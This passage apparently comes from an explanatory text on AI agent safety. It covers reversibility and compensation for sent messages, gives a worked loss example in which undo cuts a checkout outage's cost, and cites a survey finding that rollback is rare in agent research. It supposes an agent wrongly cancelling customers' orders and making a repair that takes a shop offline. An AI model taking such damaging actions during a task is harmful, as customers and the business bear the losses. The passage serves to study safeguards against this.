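An agent also can't undo a message it has sent. If it tells the shop's customers that their orders are cancelled, it can only send a correction. Engineers call this kind of follow-up compensation. Cordon can hold the email back, but once Cordon has sent it, only compensation is possible.

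Undo also can't recover losses from before the reversal, but it can prevent most of the damage that would have followed. Suppose a bad repair takes the shop's checkout offline and costs $500 a minute. If the agent reverses the repair after 10 minutes, the shop loses $5,000. If the outage would otherwise have lasted two hours, the loss would have been $60,000, so the undo prevented 92 per cent of it. In the formula for expected loss, this is a high value of r, the share of damage undone.

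Research on undo is still scarce. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 (6 per cent) offered any kind of rollback, although the search had deliberately looked for it. That number combines three abilities: correcting the agent's own memory, reversing a partly finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. The last was the rarest in the survey. None of the 435 works reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information became corrupted, or what resources it required.
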